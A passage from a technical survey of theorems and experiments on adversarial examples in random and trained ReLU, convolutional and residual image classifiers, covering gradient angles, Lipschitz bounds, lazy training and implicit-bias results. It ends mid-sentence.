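ReLU outputs are never negative, so two output vectors can't point in opposite directions. For perpendicular inputs (θ = 90°), the formula gives cos θ′ = 1/π, so θ′ = 71.4° after one layer. Applying the formula again gives 60.4° after two layers.

In the limit of infinite width, two inputs that form an angle θ in the last hidden layer get different labels with probability θ/180°. The share of ReLUs that keep their state between two inputs is 1 − θ/180° in each layer, where θ is the angle between the inputs to that layer. The product of these shares over all layers is the cosine of the angle between the gradients at the two inputs, and this angle determines how much the gradient changes. The table covers two pairs of inputs. The first pair is perpendicular. The second is an input of length 55 (d = 3,072) and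 the same input after a perturbation of length 1 in a direction that does not depend on the weights. The perturbation turns the input by 1.03°.

| Hidden layers | Angle, starting from 90° | Chance of different labels | Angle, starting from 1.03° | Change in the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.4° | 40% | 1.03° | 11% |
| 2 | 60.4° | 34% | 1.03° | 15% |
| 10 | 29.4° | 16% | 1.01° | 33% |
| 100 | 4.8° | 2.7% | 0.87° | 91% |
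| 1,000 | 0.5° | 0.3% | 0.35° | 139% |

For small angles, 1/θ (with θ in radians) grows by about 1/(3π) per layer, so halving an angle takes about 9.4/θ layers. That is only a few layers for inputs that are far apart, but about 520 for this perturbation. Both theorems can therefore be true, because ten layers pull distant inputs much closer together but leave a small perturbation almost intact, and the gradient still predicts its effect fairly well. After 1,000 layers, the gradients at the two points are almost perpendicular, which corresponds to a change of 141%.

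With 3,072 inputs, a depth of d³ is about 29 billion layers, each of which would need at least 10²⁷⁹ neurons. The proof probably doesn't cover even a network this large, because it holds only for "sufficiently large" d. It bounds the distance between two inputs after ℓ layers by a quantity proportional to exp(−√ℓ/(2000d)). At d = 3,072 and ℓ = d³, this factor is still 0.97, and making it as small as the proof requires would take around 3 × 10¹⁶ layers.

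The true threshold is probably much lower. The theorem covers all inputs at once, and the largest difference between any two outputs can be about √d times the typical difference between two given outputs. For an infinitely wide network with 3,072 inputs, the angle formula then suggests that the output becomes nearly constant after some thousands of layers. This rough estimate ignores the random fluctuations that build up in a deep network of finite width. Either way, practical depths lie between those the two theorems cover. Networks of practical depth also often rely on skip connections, which the angle formula leaves out.

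### A steep function that never crosses zero

The lemma about the gradient's random direction holds at every depth, which seems to contradict the theorem about extreme depth. At a typical input of length √d, the gradient implies that the label changes at a distance of about 1, but by the theorem no adversarial example exists anywhere.

The length of the gradient does not resolve the contradiction. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Near-optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, scale the weights so that each layer preserves the length of its input on average. For inputs of length 1, the output has a typical size of 1. They prove that the gradient at any fixed nonzero input has a length between c√d and C√d with high probability, where c and C do not depend on the depth. The result requires a width of at least a constant times L² ln(eL) for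 L hidden layers. The networks in the theorem about extreme depth are much wider than that, so their gradients are as long as those of shallow networks, up to a constant factor.

The slope must therefore reverse before the output has changed much. The function g(t) = 1 + 0.01 sin(1000t) behaves the same way. At t = 0 it has value 1 and slope 10, so the predicted distance to zero is 0.1, but g never falls below 0.99. In a very deep random network, the gradient at x correctly predicts the effect of a tiny step but is almost useless for predicting the effect of a step of length 1.

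### The typical input and the worst input

The gradient at a fixed input describes how sensitive the network is at a typical point. The l2 Lipschitz constant describes the worst case: it is the largest value of |f(x) − f(y)|/‖x − y‖₂ over all pairs of inputs, which for a ReLU network equals the length of the steepest gradient anywhere. For networks without biases, Dirksen and colleagues prove that with high probability

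$$\mathrm{Lip}_2(f) \le C\sqrt{d\,\ln(eL)} .$$

The first version of the paper had an upper bound of order √(d ln(N/d)), where N is the width. The revised upper bound no longer grows with the width, and there is a lower bound of the same order. The largest gradient is longer than the gradient at a typical input only by a factor of order √ln(eL), where L is the number of hidden layers. Ignoring constants, this factor is 1 for one hidden layer and about 2.4 for 100.

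This bound limits how close an adversarial example can be. The output has to change by |f(x)| before the label changes, so the true distance is at least |f(x)|/Lip₂(f). For these random networks, the true distance can therefore be shorter than the predicted distance by at most a factor of order √ln(eL). It can be much longer, or infinite, as in the extremely deep networks. A large Lipschitz constant doesn't prove that a given input has an adversarial example.

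The proof uses the layer-by-layer identity of Bartlett and colleagues but counts the ReLUs that switch between x and y differently. In the first layer, these are the ReLUs whose boundary hyperplanes separate the two points, and results on random hyperplanes bound their number for all sufficiently close pairs of points at once. The width condition is N ≥ C d L⁴ ln²(eL). With C = 1, two hidden layers and 3,072 inputs, this requires about 141,000 neurons per layer, compared with 10¹⁸⁹¹ for the proof that the gradient is nearly constant. The condition here is for an upper limit on the steepness, which is easier to prove.

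How much the worst input differs from a typical one also depends on the norm. For l∞ perturbations, the relevant slope is the l1 norm of the gradient, which is of order d at a fixed input and at most of order d√ln(eL) anywhere, so the gap is again small. For l1 perturbations, which include changes to a single coordinate, the relevant slope is the largest entry of the gradient. It is of order √ln d at a fixed input, but of order √d or more at the worst input when the number of layers is fixed. For d = 3,072, √ln d is about 2.8 and √d is about 55. So some inputs are far more sensitive to a change in one coordinate than a typical input is, and a theorem about a fixed input does not reveal them.

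### Sensitivity to random perturbations

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, average over the perturbations as well. Their measure, called perturbation stability, is the average size of

$$\nabla f(x)^{\top}(\hat x-x),$$

where x comes from the data and x̂ is a random point in an l2 ball of radius ε around it. Despite the name, a larger value means a more sensitive network. The average also covers the draw of the initial weights.

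For a network with one output and 3,072 inputs, a random perturbation changes the linear prediction about 1.4% (0.8/√3072) as much as a gradient step of the same length does. The measure is therefore far too small to describe an attack directly, but it still reflects the average length of the gradient, because a longer gradient increases both effects in the same proportion.

Zhu and colleagues bound this measure for networks in the lazy regime, where training hardly moves the weights from their initial values. With the initialisation of He and colleagues, which preserves the signal's size from layer to layer, the bound on the measure divided by ε is, up to a constant,

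$$\sqrt{\frac{L^3m}{d}}\;e^{-m/L^3}+\sqrt{\frac{o}{d}}$$

for L layers of weights, hidden width m and o outputs. For ten layers on MNIST, it rises from 4.6 at width 16 to about 15 at width 500, then drops to 0.11 at width 16,384. So more width first raises the bound and then lowers it. More depth raises the bound if the width is fixed, but once m is much larger than L³, depth has almost no effect. This agrees with the gradient lengths that Dirksen and colleagues found for wide networks.

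An upper bound can rise and fall without the sensitivity doing so. An earlier bound by Huang and colleagues instead grows with the square root of the width and exponentially with the depth. For ten layers of width 16,384 and another common initialisation, it is about 740,000, while Zhu and colleagues' bound is about 1, again leaving out constants. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether width and depth help comes from differences between upper bounds, some of which are extremely loose.

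Zhu and colleagues therefore also trained fully connected networks on MNIST, with 2 to 10 layers and widths from 16 to 16,384. At every depth, measured sensitivity first rose with width and then fell. Sensitivity increased with depth under He initialisation but decreased with depth under LeCun initialisation, which gives the weights half the variance. The theory predicts this difference, since the bound for LeCun initialisation has an extra factor of (1/√2)^(L−2), where L is the number of layers. For ten layers, this factor is 1/16.

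Before training, however, this factor has no effect on adversarial examples. Halving the variance divides all weights in a layer by √2. In a ReLU network without biases, this divides the output and its gradient by the same number. Every label and every distance to the decision boundary stays the same, so a random network with LeCun initialisation is exactly as easy to fool as one with He initialisation. Training can break this equivalence, because it fits outputs of different initial sizes to the same labels. Perturbation stability does not take margins into account, so it cannot show whether the trained networks with LeCun initialisation are harder to fool, which depends on their sensitivity relative to their margins.

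The same problem affects the result for networks whose weights move a lot in training. Zhu and colleagues prove that in two-layer networks that start from very small weights, sensitivity early in training falls as width grows. Their experiments also show lower sensitivity than in the lazy regime. But the outputs of such networks start close to zero, and the starting weights in the theorem shrink as width grows. Low sensitivity early in training may therefore reflect small outputs rather than a distant decision boundary.

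## What has been proved about convolutional and residual networks?

The theorems on random networks described so far assume fully connected layers, but most residual networks for images also use convolutions and skip connections. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proves that adversarial examples exist for random convolutional networks without skip connections. Most of the results on residual networks discussed here concern gradients and how much the output changes, not whether the label changes.

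### Rotating the input instead of the weights

The input to a convolutional layer has n positions with d channels each. A CIFAR-10 image, for example, has 1,024 positions and three channels. Daniely's proof applies the same rotation to the channel vector at every position, which for a colour image means applying the same colour change to every pixel.

The first layer multiplies the channel vectors by a matrix of random weights. With Gaussian weights, rotating the input has the same effect as drawing a different matrix from the same distribution, a property called rotation invariance. So one can fix the network and rotate the input x at random, instead of fixing x and drawing a random network.

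The proof also requires balance, meaning that at least a share p of all rotated versions of x must give a positive output and at least a share p a negative one. By an isoperimetric inequality, in high dimensions any set that contains a fixed share of all rotations comes close to almost every other rotation. A randomly rotated x therefore probably lies close to both inputs that give positive outputs and inputs that give negative ones. The same geometry gave adversarial examples for inputs spread evenly over a sphere, but here the randomness comes from the weights, so the images can have any distribution.

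For a balanced network, and leaving aside the case f(x) = 0, the probability that no input within distance ε has the other sign is at most

$$2\exp\!\left(-\frac{(d-2)\,\varepsilon^2p^2}{8\,\|x\|_{\mathrm{sp}}^2}\right),$$

where ‖x‖_sp is the largest singular value of the d × n matrix of channel vectors. It is never larger than the length of x, and much smaller if the channel vectors point in many different directions.

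Balance is easy to prove for odd activation functions such as tanh, for which f(−x) = −f(x). If d is even, negating every channel vector is a rotation, so the output is positive for half of the rotated inputs and negative for the other half. This holds at any depth and width.

The ReLU is not an odd function, so Daniely proves balance differently. He takes about √(log d) random rotations of x and shows that their representations in the last hidden layer stay a constant distance apart. The random weights of the output layer then almost certainly give at least one of them a positive output and another a negative one. This yields p = 1/log d with probability approaching 1 as d grows. The result holds only for a fixed number of layers, because the constant shrinks with depth. Some limit on depth is unavoidable, since an extremely deep plain ReLU network gives every input the same label.

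A fully connected network is the special case n = 1. For 3,072 inputs and an x of length 55, the bound guarantees an adversarial example within a distance of 10.9 with 95% probability if the activations are odd functions. For a balanced ReLU network, the distance is 44, which is most of the length of x. These guarantees are loose, because a gradient step of length about 1 is typically enough to find an adversarial example.

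The theorems also don't cover ordinary colour images with a standard convolutional first layer, because these images have only three channels. The theorem for odd activations needs an even number of channels, and the ReLU theorem needs the number of channels d to be much larger than log(nd), which is about 8 for a CIFAR-10 image. Rotations of a three-dimensional colour space offer too few directions for the isoperimetric argument. A first layer that cuts the image into separate patches of 16 × 16 pixels would fit the theorems better, because each patch can be treated as a single position with 768 channels.

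The proof shows that there is a nearby input for which the network's output has the opposite sign but, unlike the theorems about gradient steps, gives no way to find it.

### Do invariance and balance survive skip connections?

Daniely's theorems cover only layered networks. What they imply for residual networks is an inference from the proof, not a result in the paper.

Rotation invariance still holds if the network starts with an ordinary random convolution, as the networks of He and colleagues do. The argument uses only the first layer, so the rest of the network can be any function independent of that layer's weights, including one with skip connections. The argument fails if a skip connection carries the raw image around the first layer, because that path bypasses the random matrix.

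The balance theorem for odd activations also extends to random residual networks of any depth, as long as there are no biases. This is because if a branch F is odd, then u + F(u) is odd too, and so is any chain of such blocks.

For ReLUs, balance would need a new proof showing that rotated versions of x stay apart up to the last hidden layer. A skip connection should help, because it carries the difference between two inputs past the ReLUs.

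To see by how much, take a very wide block that adds u to a random branch W₂ max(0, W₁u), with weights scaled so that both have the same variance. The random matrix W₂ makes the two parts uncorrelated on average. If two inputs to the block form an angle θ, the angle θ′ between the outputs then satisfies

$$\cos\theta' = \frac12\left[\cos\theta+\frac{\sin\theta}{\pi}+\Big(1-\frac{\theta}{\pi}\Big)\cos\theta\right].$$

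With equal branches, the cosine of the angle θ between two inputs after a residual block is the average of the old cosine and the cosine that a plain ReLU layer would produce. Perpendicular inputs are 80.8° apart after one block, compared with 71.4° after one plain layer. Inputs still converge, but at small angles 1/θ grows by 1/(6π) per block, half as fast as in a plain network.

Rescaling the branches has a much larger effect. If every block normalises its branch's input so that each branch adds the same variance, the variance of the sum grows from block to block, and the l-th branch contributes only 1/(l + 1) of it. The table compares the three cases for inputs that start at 90°.

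| Layers or blocks | Plain layers | Equal branches | Branches with normalised input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.4° | 45.0° | 64° |
| 100 | 4.8° | 9.2° | 50° |
| 1,000 | 0.5° | 1.1° | 41° |

After 100 normalised blocks, two such inputs would still get different labels in about 28% of random networks. This suggests, but does not prove, that residual ReLU networks stay balanced at much greater depths than plain ones. The calculation leaves out the ReLU that He and colleagues place after the addition, which would pull inputs closer together, and the mean subtraction in batch normalisation, which tends to keep them apart.

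### Gradients that lose their correlation

Even if adversarial examples exist, a single gradient step finds them only if the gradient remains useful over the whole step. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) calculated how similar a newly initialised network's gradients are at two different inputs. They wanted to explain why very deep plain networks are hard to train, and did not study attacks.

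The gradient is a sum over paths through the network, and a path contributes only if all of its ReLUs are on. Because the weights are random, different paths are uncorrelated, so the correlation between the gradients at two inputs depends on how many paths are on for both. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that half of the neurons in each layer are on for each input and a quarter are on for both, as would be expected if each neuron were on or off at random, independently for each input. Over L layers, the correlation is then (1/2)^L without skip connections and (3/4)^L with them. For ten layers, these are about 0.001 and 0.056.

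With batch normalisation and each residual branch scaled by a factor β, the correlation falls only as 1/(β√L), where L is the number of layers. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues give a typical correlation of 0.7 when β = 0.1 and 0.1 when β = 1. Without skip connections, the correlation is indistinguishable from zero.

"The Shattered Gradients Problem" also plots the gradients of small random networks at 256 evenly spaced points on a line. The gradient of a 24-layer plain network looked like white noise, while that of a 50-layer residual network with β = 0.1 kept visible structure. In convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, gradients at different images lost their shared structure faster without skip connections.

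The assumption about co-active neurons affects how these results apply to attacks. Balduzzi and colleagues found that in plain networks without batch normalisation, the share of neurons on for both inputs rises with depth, so the formula understates the correlation. More importantly, an image and its attacked version are much closer together than a typical pair of inputs. At an angle θ, an equal-variance block multiplies the correlation between gradients by 1 − θ/360°, compared with 1 − θ/180° for a plain layer. At 90° these factors are 3/4 and 1/2, as in the theorems, but the perturbation in the earlier example turns the input by only about 1°, where both factors are close to 1.

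At that angle, the gradient changes by 24% with ten equal-variance blocks and by 33% with ten plain layers. With 100 blocks or layers, the changes are 69% and 91%. If anything, skip connections should therefore make a single gradient step more reliable on a deep random network. This calculation covers typical directions, and a proof would again have to handle directions that an attacker chooses using the weights.

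### Counting paths to find the gradient's length

An attack also depends on the length of the gradient. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proves that, for a wide class of random networks, the typical length does not depend on the architecture.

Their proof also sums over paths. If a neuron has k inputs, He initialisation gives each of its weights a variance of 2/k, and its ReLU is on half the time, so each connection on a path contributes a factor of 1/k to the expected squared gradient. These factors are also the probabilities in a random walk that starts at an output and moves back towards the image, choosing among each neuron's k incoming connections with equal probability. The product of the factors along a path is the probability that the walk follows that path. Since the walk always ends at some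 pixel, the path probabilities add up to 1, and the expected squared l2 length of the gradient is therefore also 1.

This works for fully connected and convolutional layers, with or without strides (filters that skip positions). If all pixels have the same kinds of paths to the output, each coordinate of the gradient is typically about 1/√d in size, where d is now the total number of pixel values. The gradient's l1 norm, which determines the effect of FGSM, then grows like √d. If the coordinates are roughly Gaussian, this norm is about 44 for a CIFAR-10 image and 310 for a 224 × 224 colour image.

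Goodfellow and colleagues predicted that, for weights of fixed average size, the effect grows in proportion to d. But standard initialisation makes weights smaller when a neuron has more inputs, which reduces the growth to √d.

This conclusion is about the gradient and the first-order increase in the loss, and does not show whether the label changes. In the bias-free random networks discussed earlier, the output stays about the same size as the dimension d grows, provided the pixel values do too, so the predicted l∞ distance to the decision boundary shrinks like 1/√d. The margin can be different after training.

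The proof assumes that each ReLU switches off half its inputs independently of the weights. In a real network the activation pattern depends on the weights, so the assumption is an approximation, though a good one at initialisation. The theorem does not cover residual networks, because a skip connection has a fixed weight of 1 instead of a random one with mean zero. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues say the principles extend naturally to residual networks. Average pooling has fixed weights too, and a separate theorem shows that averaging over *a* values divides the gradient's length by √*a*. In their experiments, trained networks with average pooling were more robust than those with strides or max-pooling, but less so than the theorem suggested.

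One experiment tested whether adversarial vulnerability still depends on input dimension d after training, using CIFAR-10 images enlarged from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels. The larger images contain no new information, and the networks all had the same number of parameters. As d increased, accuracy stayed the same, but the average l1 norm of the loss gradient grew like √d and PGD attacks succeeded more often. Training on PGD examples weakened this dependence, and strong enough PGD training removed it.

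From about epoch 40 of training, the cross-entropy loss on test images rose while the share of wrong labels continued to fall.

### The adversarial loss with and without shortcuts

In a residual network, the length of the gradient depends on depth. Balduzzi and colleagues find that, with He initialisation and no normalisation, every skip connection doubles the gradient's variance. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025) include the same effect in a theory of adversarial training in *Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective*.

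They start from the exact formula f(x) = J(x)x + a(x), where J is the matrix V of the linear region that contains x. For very wide random networks, they prove that the entries of J(x) at any given input are independent Gaussians with variance ω^L/d. For ReLUs and weights of variance σ²/N in layers of width N,

$$\omega = \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\ \text{ without shortcuts},\qquad \omega = 1+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\ \text{ with shortcuts}.$$

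Their adversarial loss is the largest change in the outputs that a perturbation of size ε can cause. It does not involve the correct label. If they measure the perturbation in the lp norm and the outputs in the lq norm, the bound is

$$\max_{\|\eta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\|f(x+\eta)-f(x)\|_q \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\beta_{p,q}\,\omega^{L/2}.$$

The factor β depends on the norms and on the numbers of inputs and outputs. When both norms are l∞, β is √(2d/π), or 44 for 3,072 inputs, the same value as the l1 norm of the gradient above. With He initialisation (σ² = 2), ω is 1 in a network without shortcuts, so depth has no effect on the bound. Adding shortcuts raises ω to 2, and ten layers then multiply the bound by 32.

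This makes the residual network no easier to fool, because without biases its outputs also grow by a factor of 32. The predicted l2 distance to the decision boundary therefore remains about 1 for an input of length √d.

The factor 1/2 in ω comes from mean-field theory, which treats the input to each ReLU in a very wide layer as Gaussian, so that each ReLU is on with probability 1/2. This is reasonable for an input chosen independently of the weights. But the proof of the loss bound uses the largest norm of J over all inputs, and an input with an unusual activation pattern can have a J with a larger norm than a typical input does. Dirksen and colleagues showed that in plain networks this difference is small for l2 perturbations but can be large for l1. The proof therefore needs more justification for extending the result from a typical input to all inputs, especially for l1.

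The numerical check of the Gaussian formula does not test this step. Kumano and colleagues drew 10,000 plain ReLU networks, each with 1,000 inputs and ten layers of width 5,000, and compared the distribution of one entry of J at the same input with the predicted Gaussian. They also report experiments confirming that the loss bounds are tight.

Adversarial training adds the adversarial loss to the ordinary one, which reduces the variance of the weights. In a plain network, this can push ω below 1. If ω falls to 0.9, the squared gradient shrinks by a factor of about 38,000 over 100 layers, and training stalls. In a residual network, the shortcuts keep ω from falling below 1, however small the weights become. Kumano and colleagues therefore conclude that adversarial training fails for deep, narrow plain networks even if their initial weights are well chosen, while residual networks can be trained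 even if theirs are not.

"Trainable" here means that the gradients do not vanish, not that the trained network resists attacks. The theory covers only early training, though in the paper's experiments width also significantly affected robustness after full training.

### Where perturbations grow in a trained ResNet

In *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems*, Rothauge, Hu and colleagues (2019) calculated the matrix of each residual block at a given image for ResNet-56 and ResNet-110, both trained on CIFAR-10. The matrix's singular values show how strongly the block stretches or shrinks perturbations in different directions.

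In most blocks, a large share of the singular values was almost exactly 1, so the block barely changed the length of perturbations in those directions. The values hardly differed between images, even though each image has its own activation pattern. The exceptions were the blocks that reduce resolution, at the start of the second and third of the network's three stages.

Rothauge and colleagues measured how perturbations grew or shrank as they passed through ResNet-110. For ten images, they compared an FGSM perturbation that changed the predicted label with random noise of the same size. Both mostly grew in the first two stages, but the FGSM perturbation grew faster. In the third stage, the random noise shrank, while the FGSM perturbation grew sharply near the end.

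This growth arose because the FGSM perturbation lined up with the direction that the last block stretches most, whereas random noise did not. It did not come from a larger number of unstable directions, since the number of singular values above 1 fell slightly towards the end of the network. The matrices from the unperturbed image predicted the growth from block to block well, so linearisation remained useful even for perturbations large enough to change the label.

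This pattern arises partly because FGSM picks the perturbation that most increases the loss at the output according to the gradient. Rothauge and colleagues say that the cause of the late jump and the role of the attack method are still unclear. They do not state the FGSM step size, so readers cannot compare the perturbations with a region radius or with the usual limit of 8/255.

Replacing the trained weights of one block with Gaussian noise of the same overall size removed the cluster of singular values at 1 and spread the values out. A half-and-half mixture of trained weights and noise had a larger cluster than the trained weights alone. The cluster therefore depends on the weights as well as the skip connection, and a random residual block can stretch perturbations quite differently from a trained one.

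## Do the theorems hold for trained networks?

Several theorems cover trained networks, but most concern two-layer networks and data with a very simple structure. Some show that training produces fragile networks, and others show that it can produce robust ones. None of the results below covers a trained deep residual network.

### What training changes

The theorems on random networks assume that the weights are drawn independently of a fixed input, but training breaks this independence. When a network trains on an input x, the gradient of the loss with respect to a first-layer neuron's weights is a multiple of x, so every training step moves these weights along the training inputs. Test images aren't used in training, but they resemble the training images, so the weights also align with directions that matter for them.

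The theorems also allow exceptions for a small share of possible weights. Training doesn't pick weights at random, so it could end at one of these exceptions every time. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) make this objection in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*.

In a random network, the gradient is almost perpendicular to x. Training can also turn the gradient towards x, which would raise the output and put the decision boundary much further away.

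### When training hardly moves the weights

A very wide network can fit its training data while every weight stays close to its starting value, because each neuron has to contribute only a tiny part of the change in the output. In this lazy regime, the network is almost a linear function of its weights, though still a nonlinear function of its input. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Ullah and colleagues, 2022) shows that two-layer networks trained in this regime remain vulnerable to an attack that takes a single gradient step.

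A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the first layer of the random network with 3,072 inputs and 10,000 neurons is trained to shift the output by about 1 at each of 300 mutually perpendicular images. Each weight vector has length 1 and has to move by only about 0.004. At a given training image, about 40 ReLUs switch, which hardly affects the gradient. The weight changes add a vector of length 0.16 to the gradient, which had length 0.71. The two are nearly perpendicular, so the gradient does not get shorter. If the trained output has size 1, the predicted distance to the decision boundary is about 1.4, while the image has length 55.

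The calculation works because there are far fewer images than inputs. It also assumes that training is lazy, which is doubtful for the networks people use. In Rothauge and colleagues' ResNet experiments, for example, replacing a block's trained weights with random ones clearly changed how the block stretched perturbations.

### Directions that the data never use

Even when training moves the weights a long way, part of each first-layer weight vector can keep its random initial value. Suppose all training inputs lie in a lower-dimensional linear subspace of the input space. Every gradient step on a first-layer neuron is then a combination of vectors in this subspace, so the part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace never changes. This part also doesn't affect the output on the training data, so it stays independent of everything the network learns.

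In *Adversarial examples exist in two-layer ReLU networks for low dimensional linear subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved that two-layer networks trained on data in such a subspace are vulnerable. The attack moves the input out of the subspace, in a direction where training has left the weights at their random initial values. If the data fill 100 of 3,072 dimensions and about half the ReLUs are on, the part of the gradient perpendicular to the subspace has a length of about 0.70, almost as much as the whole gradient before training. This gives some theoretical support to the dimpled manifold model, in which networks develop steep gradients perpendicular to the surface of natural images, although in this case the gradients were already steep before training.

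Smaller initial weights reduce the perpendicular slope, as does weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. Longer training also helps if it raises the output on the data, because the margin grows while the perpendicular slope stays the same. Real images are at best close to a curved surface, so the separation between trained and untrained directions is not exact for them.

### Margin maximisation and robustness

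Vardi and colleagues study what happens when training continues forever. Their networks have two layers and one output,

$$N(x)=\sum_j v_j\max(0,\,w_j\cdot x+b_j),$$

and the labels y are +1 or −1. Training follows gradient flow on the weights, with the exponential or logistic loss. These losses never reach zero, so once the network classifies every training point correctly, it can still lower the loss by making its outputs larger, and the weights grow without limit.

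Although the weights grow without limit, their direction settles down. Lyu and Li, and later Ji and Telgarsky, proved that it converges to a KKT point of the problem

$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_iN(x_i)\ge 1 \text{ for every training point } i,$$

where θ contains all weights and biases. A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum but need not be one. The problem asks for the smallest weights that give every training point an output of at least 1 with the correct sign. This tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well is known as implicit bias.

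For a linear classifier without a bias, the smallest weights also give the largest distance to the decision boundary. With ReLUs, small weights and large distances can conflict. Vardi and colleagues show this with d perpendicular training points of length √d, half with each label. They compare two networks that each have one neuron per point, with v_j = y_j, and output exactly ±1 on the training data. The table gives the values for d = 3,072.

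| Weights of neuron j | Bias | Sum of squared parameters | l2 region radius at a training point | l2 distance to the other label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x_j/d | −1 | 6,148 | 27.7 | at least 27.7 |
| x_j/d | 0 | 3,073 | 0 | at most about 1.4 |

In the network with biases of −1, each training point activates its own neuron and is far from activating any other. Without the biases, the parameters are smaller, but each training point lies exactly on the boundaries of the other 3,071 ReLUs. A short step can then activate all neurons of the opposite class at once, and their very small contributions add up to cancel the output.

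A single gradient step from the training point would miss this adversarial example. Software usually sets the derivative of a ReLU at zero to 0, so the gradient includes only the point's own neuron, and the boundary appears to be 55 away. A step of any length in this direction leaves the other neurons off. But if the attacker first nudges the point randomly, as PGD with a random start does, about half of the other ReLUs switch on, and a gradient step of length about 2.8 then reaches the boundary.

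### The proof that the limit is fragile

The general theorem covers m training points of length √d. Let p be the largest absolute inner product between two different points, and suppose that

$$m \le \frac{d+1}{3(p+1)} .$$

If each label has at least a fraction c of the training points, there is a single vector z = η Σ y_i x_i, with η > 0 and length of order √(d/(c²m)), such that subtracting z from any positive training point gives an output of at most −1 and adding z to any negative training point gives an output of at least 1. The theorem applies to every KKT point, whatever the network's width and initial weights.

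The proof uses the fact that, at a KKT point, each neuron's weights are a combination of the training inputs:

$$w_j = v_j\sum_i \lambda_i y_i s_{ij}x_i, \qquad b_j = v_j\sum_i \lambda_i y_i s_{ij}.$$

The numbers λ_i are never negative, and s_ij is 1 if neuron j is on at x_i and 0 if it is off (or something in between if x_i lies exactly on the boundary). For a positive training point, and with all v_j set to ±1 for simplicity, the proof goes as follows:

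1. The output at every training point is exactly 1 or −1. A larger output would force some other point to have a large coefficient λ and, at the same time, an output too large for λ to be anything but zero.
2. The inner product of w_j with Σ y_i x_i has the same sign as v_j. Each training point in w_j contributes d from its product with itself, and its products with the other points can cancel less than a third of this.
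3. Subtracting z therefore lowers the input to every neuron with a positive output weight, so these neurons cannot raise the output.
4. It also raises the input to every neuron with a negative output weight. Some of these may be off at first, but not by much, so a small part of z is enough to bring all their inputs up to zero. The rest of z then lowers the output by at least 2, from 1 to −1 or below.

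This argument depends only on whether each neuron's input rises or falls, so it needs neither sign stability nor local linearity. The vector z depends only on the training data, so the same attack works on every network that gradient flow might converge to. By contrast, finding the universal step for random networks required knowing the weights.

In the limit, the weights have no component perpendicular to the subspace containing the training data, so the attack that leaves this subspace no longer works. The vector z is a sum of training inputs, so it stays within the subspace.

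### How large the perturbation is

A linear classifier with weights Σ y_i x_i / d shows roughly how large the perturbations are. If the m training points are perpendicular, its output is 1 or −1 at each of them and its gradient has length √(m/d), so the decision boundary is √(d/m) away. When m is proportional to d, this distance is constant, while the inputs have length √d. For about √d random training points, up to logarithmic factors, the theorem gives a perturbation of order d^{1/4}.

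The proof's constants weaken the guarantee at realistic sizes. For 3,072 inputs and 1,024 perpendicular points with balanced labels, the proof gives a perturbation of length 8.7. The robust network above needs a perturbation of length at least 27.7, so the proved difference is about a factor of three.

The condition on the data is much more restrictive. Two random points of length √3072 typically have an inner product of around 55 in absolute value, and the largest value among many pairs is higher. The theorem then allows only about eight training points, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. An extension requires the condition only for points whose output is exactly ±1, but one can't know the number of such points in advance.

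Vardi and colleagues therefore trained networks on larger sets of random points, with d between 100 and 1,000 and up to d^1.5 points (about 32,000 at d = 1,000). To get close to the limit that training approaches, they raised the learning rate during training and continued until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰. Perturbations along a single direction, with length well below √d, still flipped the network's classification of every point near the margin, and at least 92% of the training points were near the margin. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. These experiments suggest that the limit on the number of points comes from the proof, but they use random points with random labels, so there is no pattern to learn.

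### Clusters and test inputs

The theorem of Vardi and colleagues covers only attacks on training points. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends it to test inputs. The data come from k clusters, each with a single label. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular, and each input is a centre plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ ≤ 1 per coordinate.

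They prove that with at least k ln²(d) training points, every KKT point classifies new inputs correctly with high probability. But with the same high probability, a perturbation of order √(d/(c²k)), where c is the share of clusters in the smaller class, changes the label the network assigns to a new input. This perturbation is a multiple of the sum of all cluster centres, each multiplied by its label. A robust network exists here too. It has one neuron per cluster, and only a perturbation longer than √d/8 can change the label it assigns.

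These networks generalise well, so their fragility is not caused by overfitting. If the clusters are tight, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point is also accurate on new inputs, and changing its prediction takes a perturbation of order √d.

This theorem allows much more training data than the earlier one but limits the number of clusters. With σ = 1/√d, which gives the noise vector a length of about 1, the condition allows nine perpendicular clusters in 3,072 input dimensions. With σ = 1, even two clusters would require about 1.4 million dimensions. The condition also makes the data linearly separable with high probability, so classifying it doesn't require a neural network. Frei and colleagues conjecture that the result holds for many more clusters, even when no linear classifier can separate the data.

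### Changing the activation function

Min and Vidal (2024) ask in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* whether a different activation function would lead gradient flow to a robust network. They use K clusters with perpendicular centres μ_k, scaled to length 1, and replace each neuron's output by

$$\frac{\max(0,\,w_j\cdot x)^p}{\|w_j\|^{p-1}} .$$

For p = 1 this is an ordinary ReLU. For larger p, the neuron responds much less to inputs that point away from its weights, and the network is no longer piecewise linear.

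Min and Vidal expect ReLU neurons to line up with the average centre of each class, and neurons with p ≥ 3 to line up with individual cluster centres. *Feature Averaging* (2024) describes this averaging as an implicit bias of gradient descent that makes networks non-robust. It also assumes clusters with perpendicular centres.

To see the effect on robustness, start at the centre of a positive cluster. A network that has learned the averages outputs 1 there. A perturbation of length r, spread evenly over all K centres with the right signs, lowers the output by r√K and reaches the boundary at r = 1/√K. The network that has learned the individual centres instead computes

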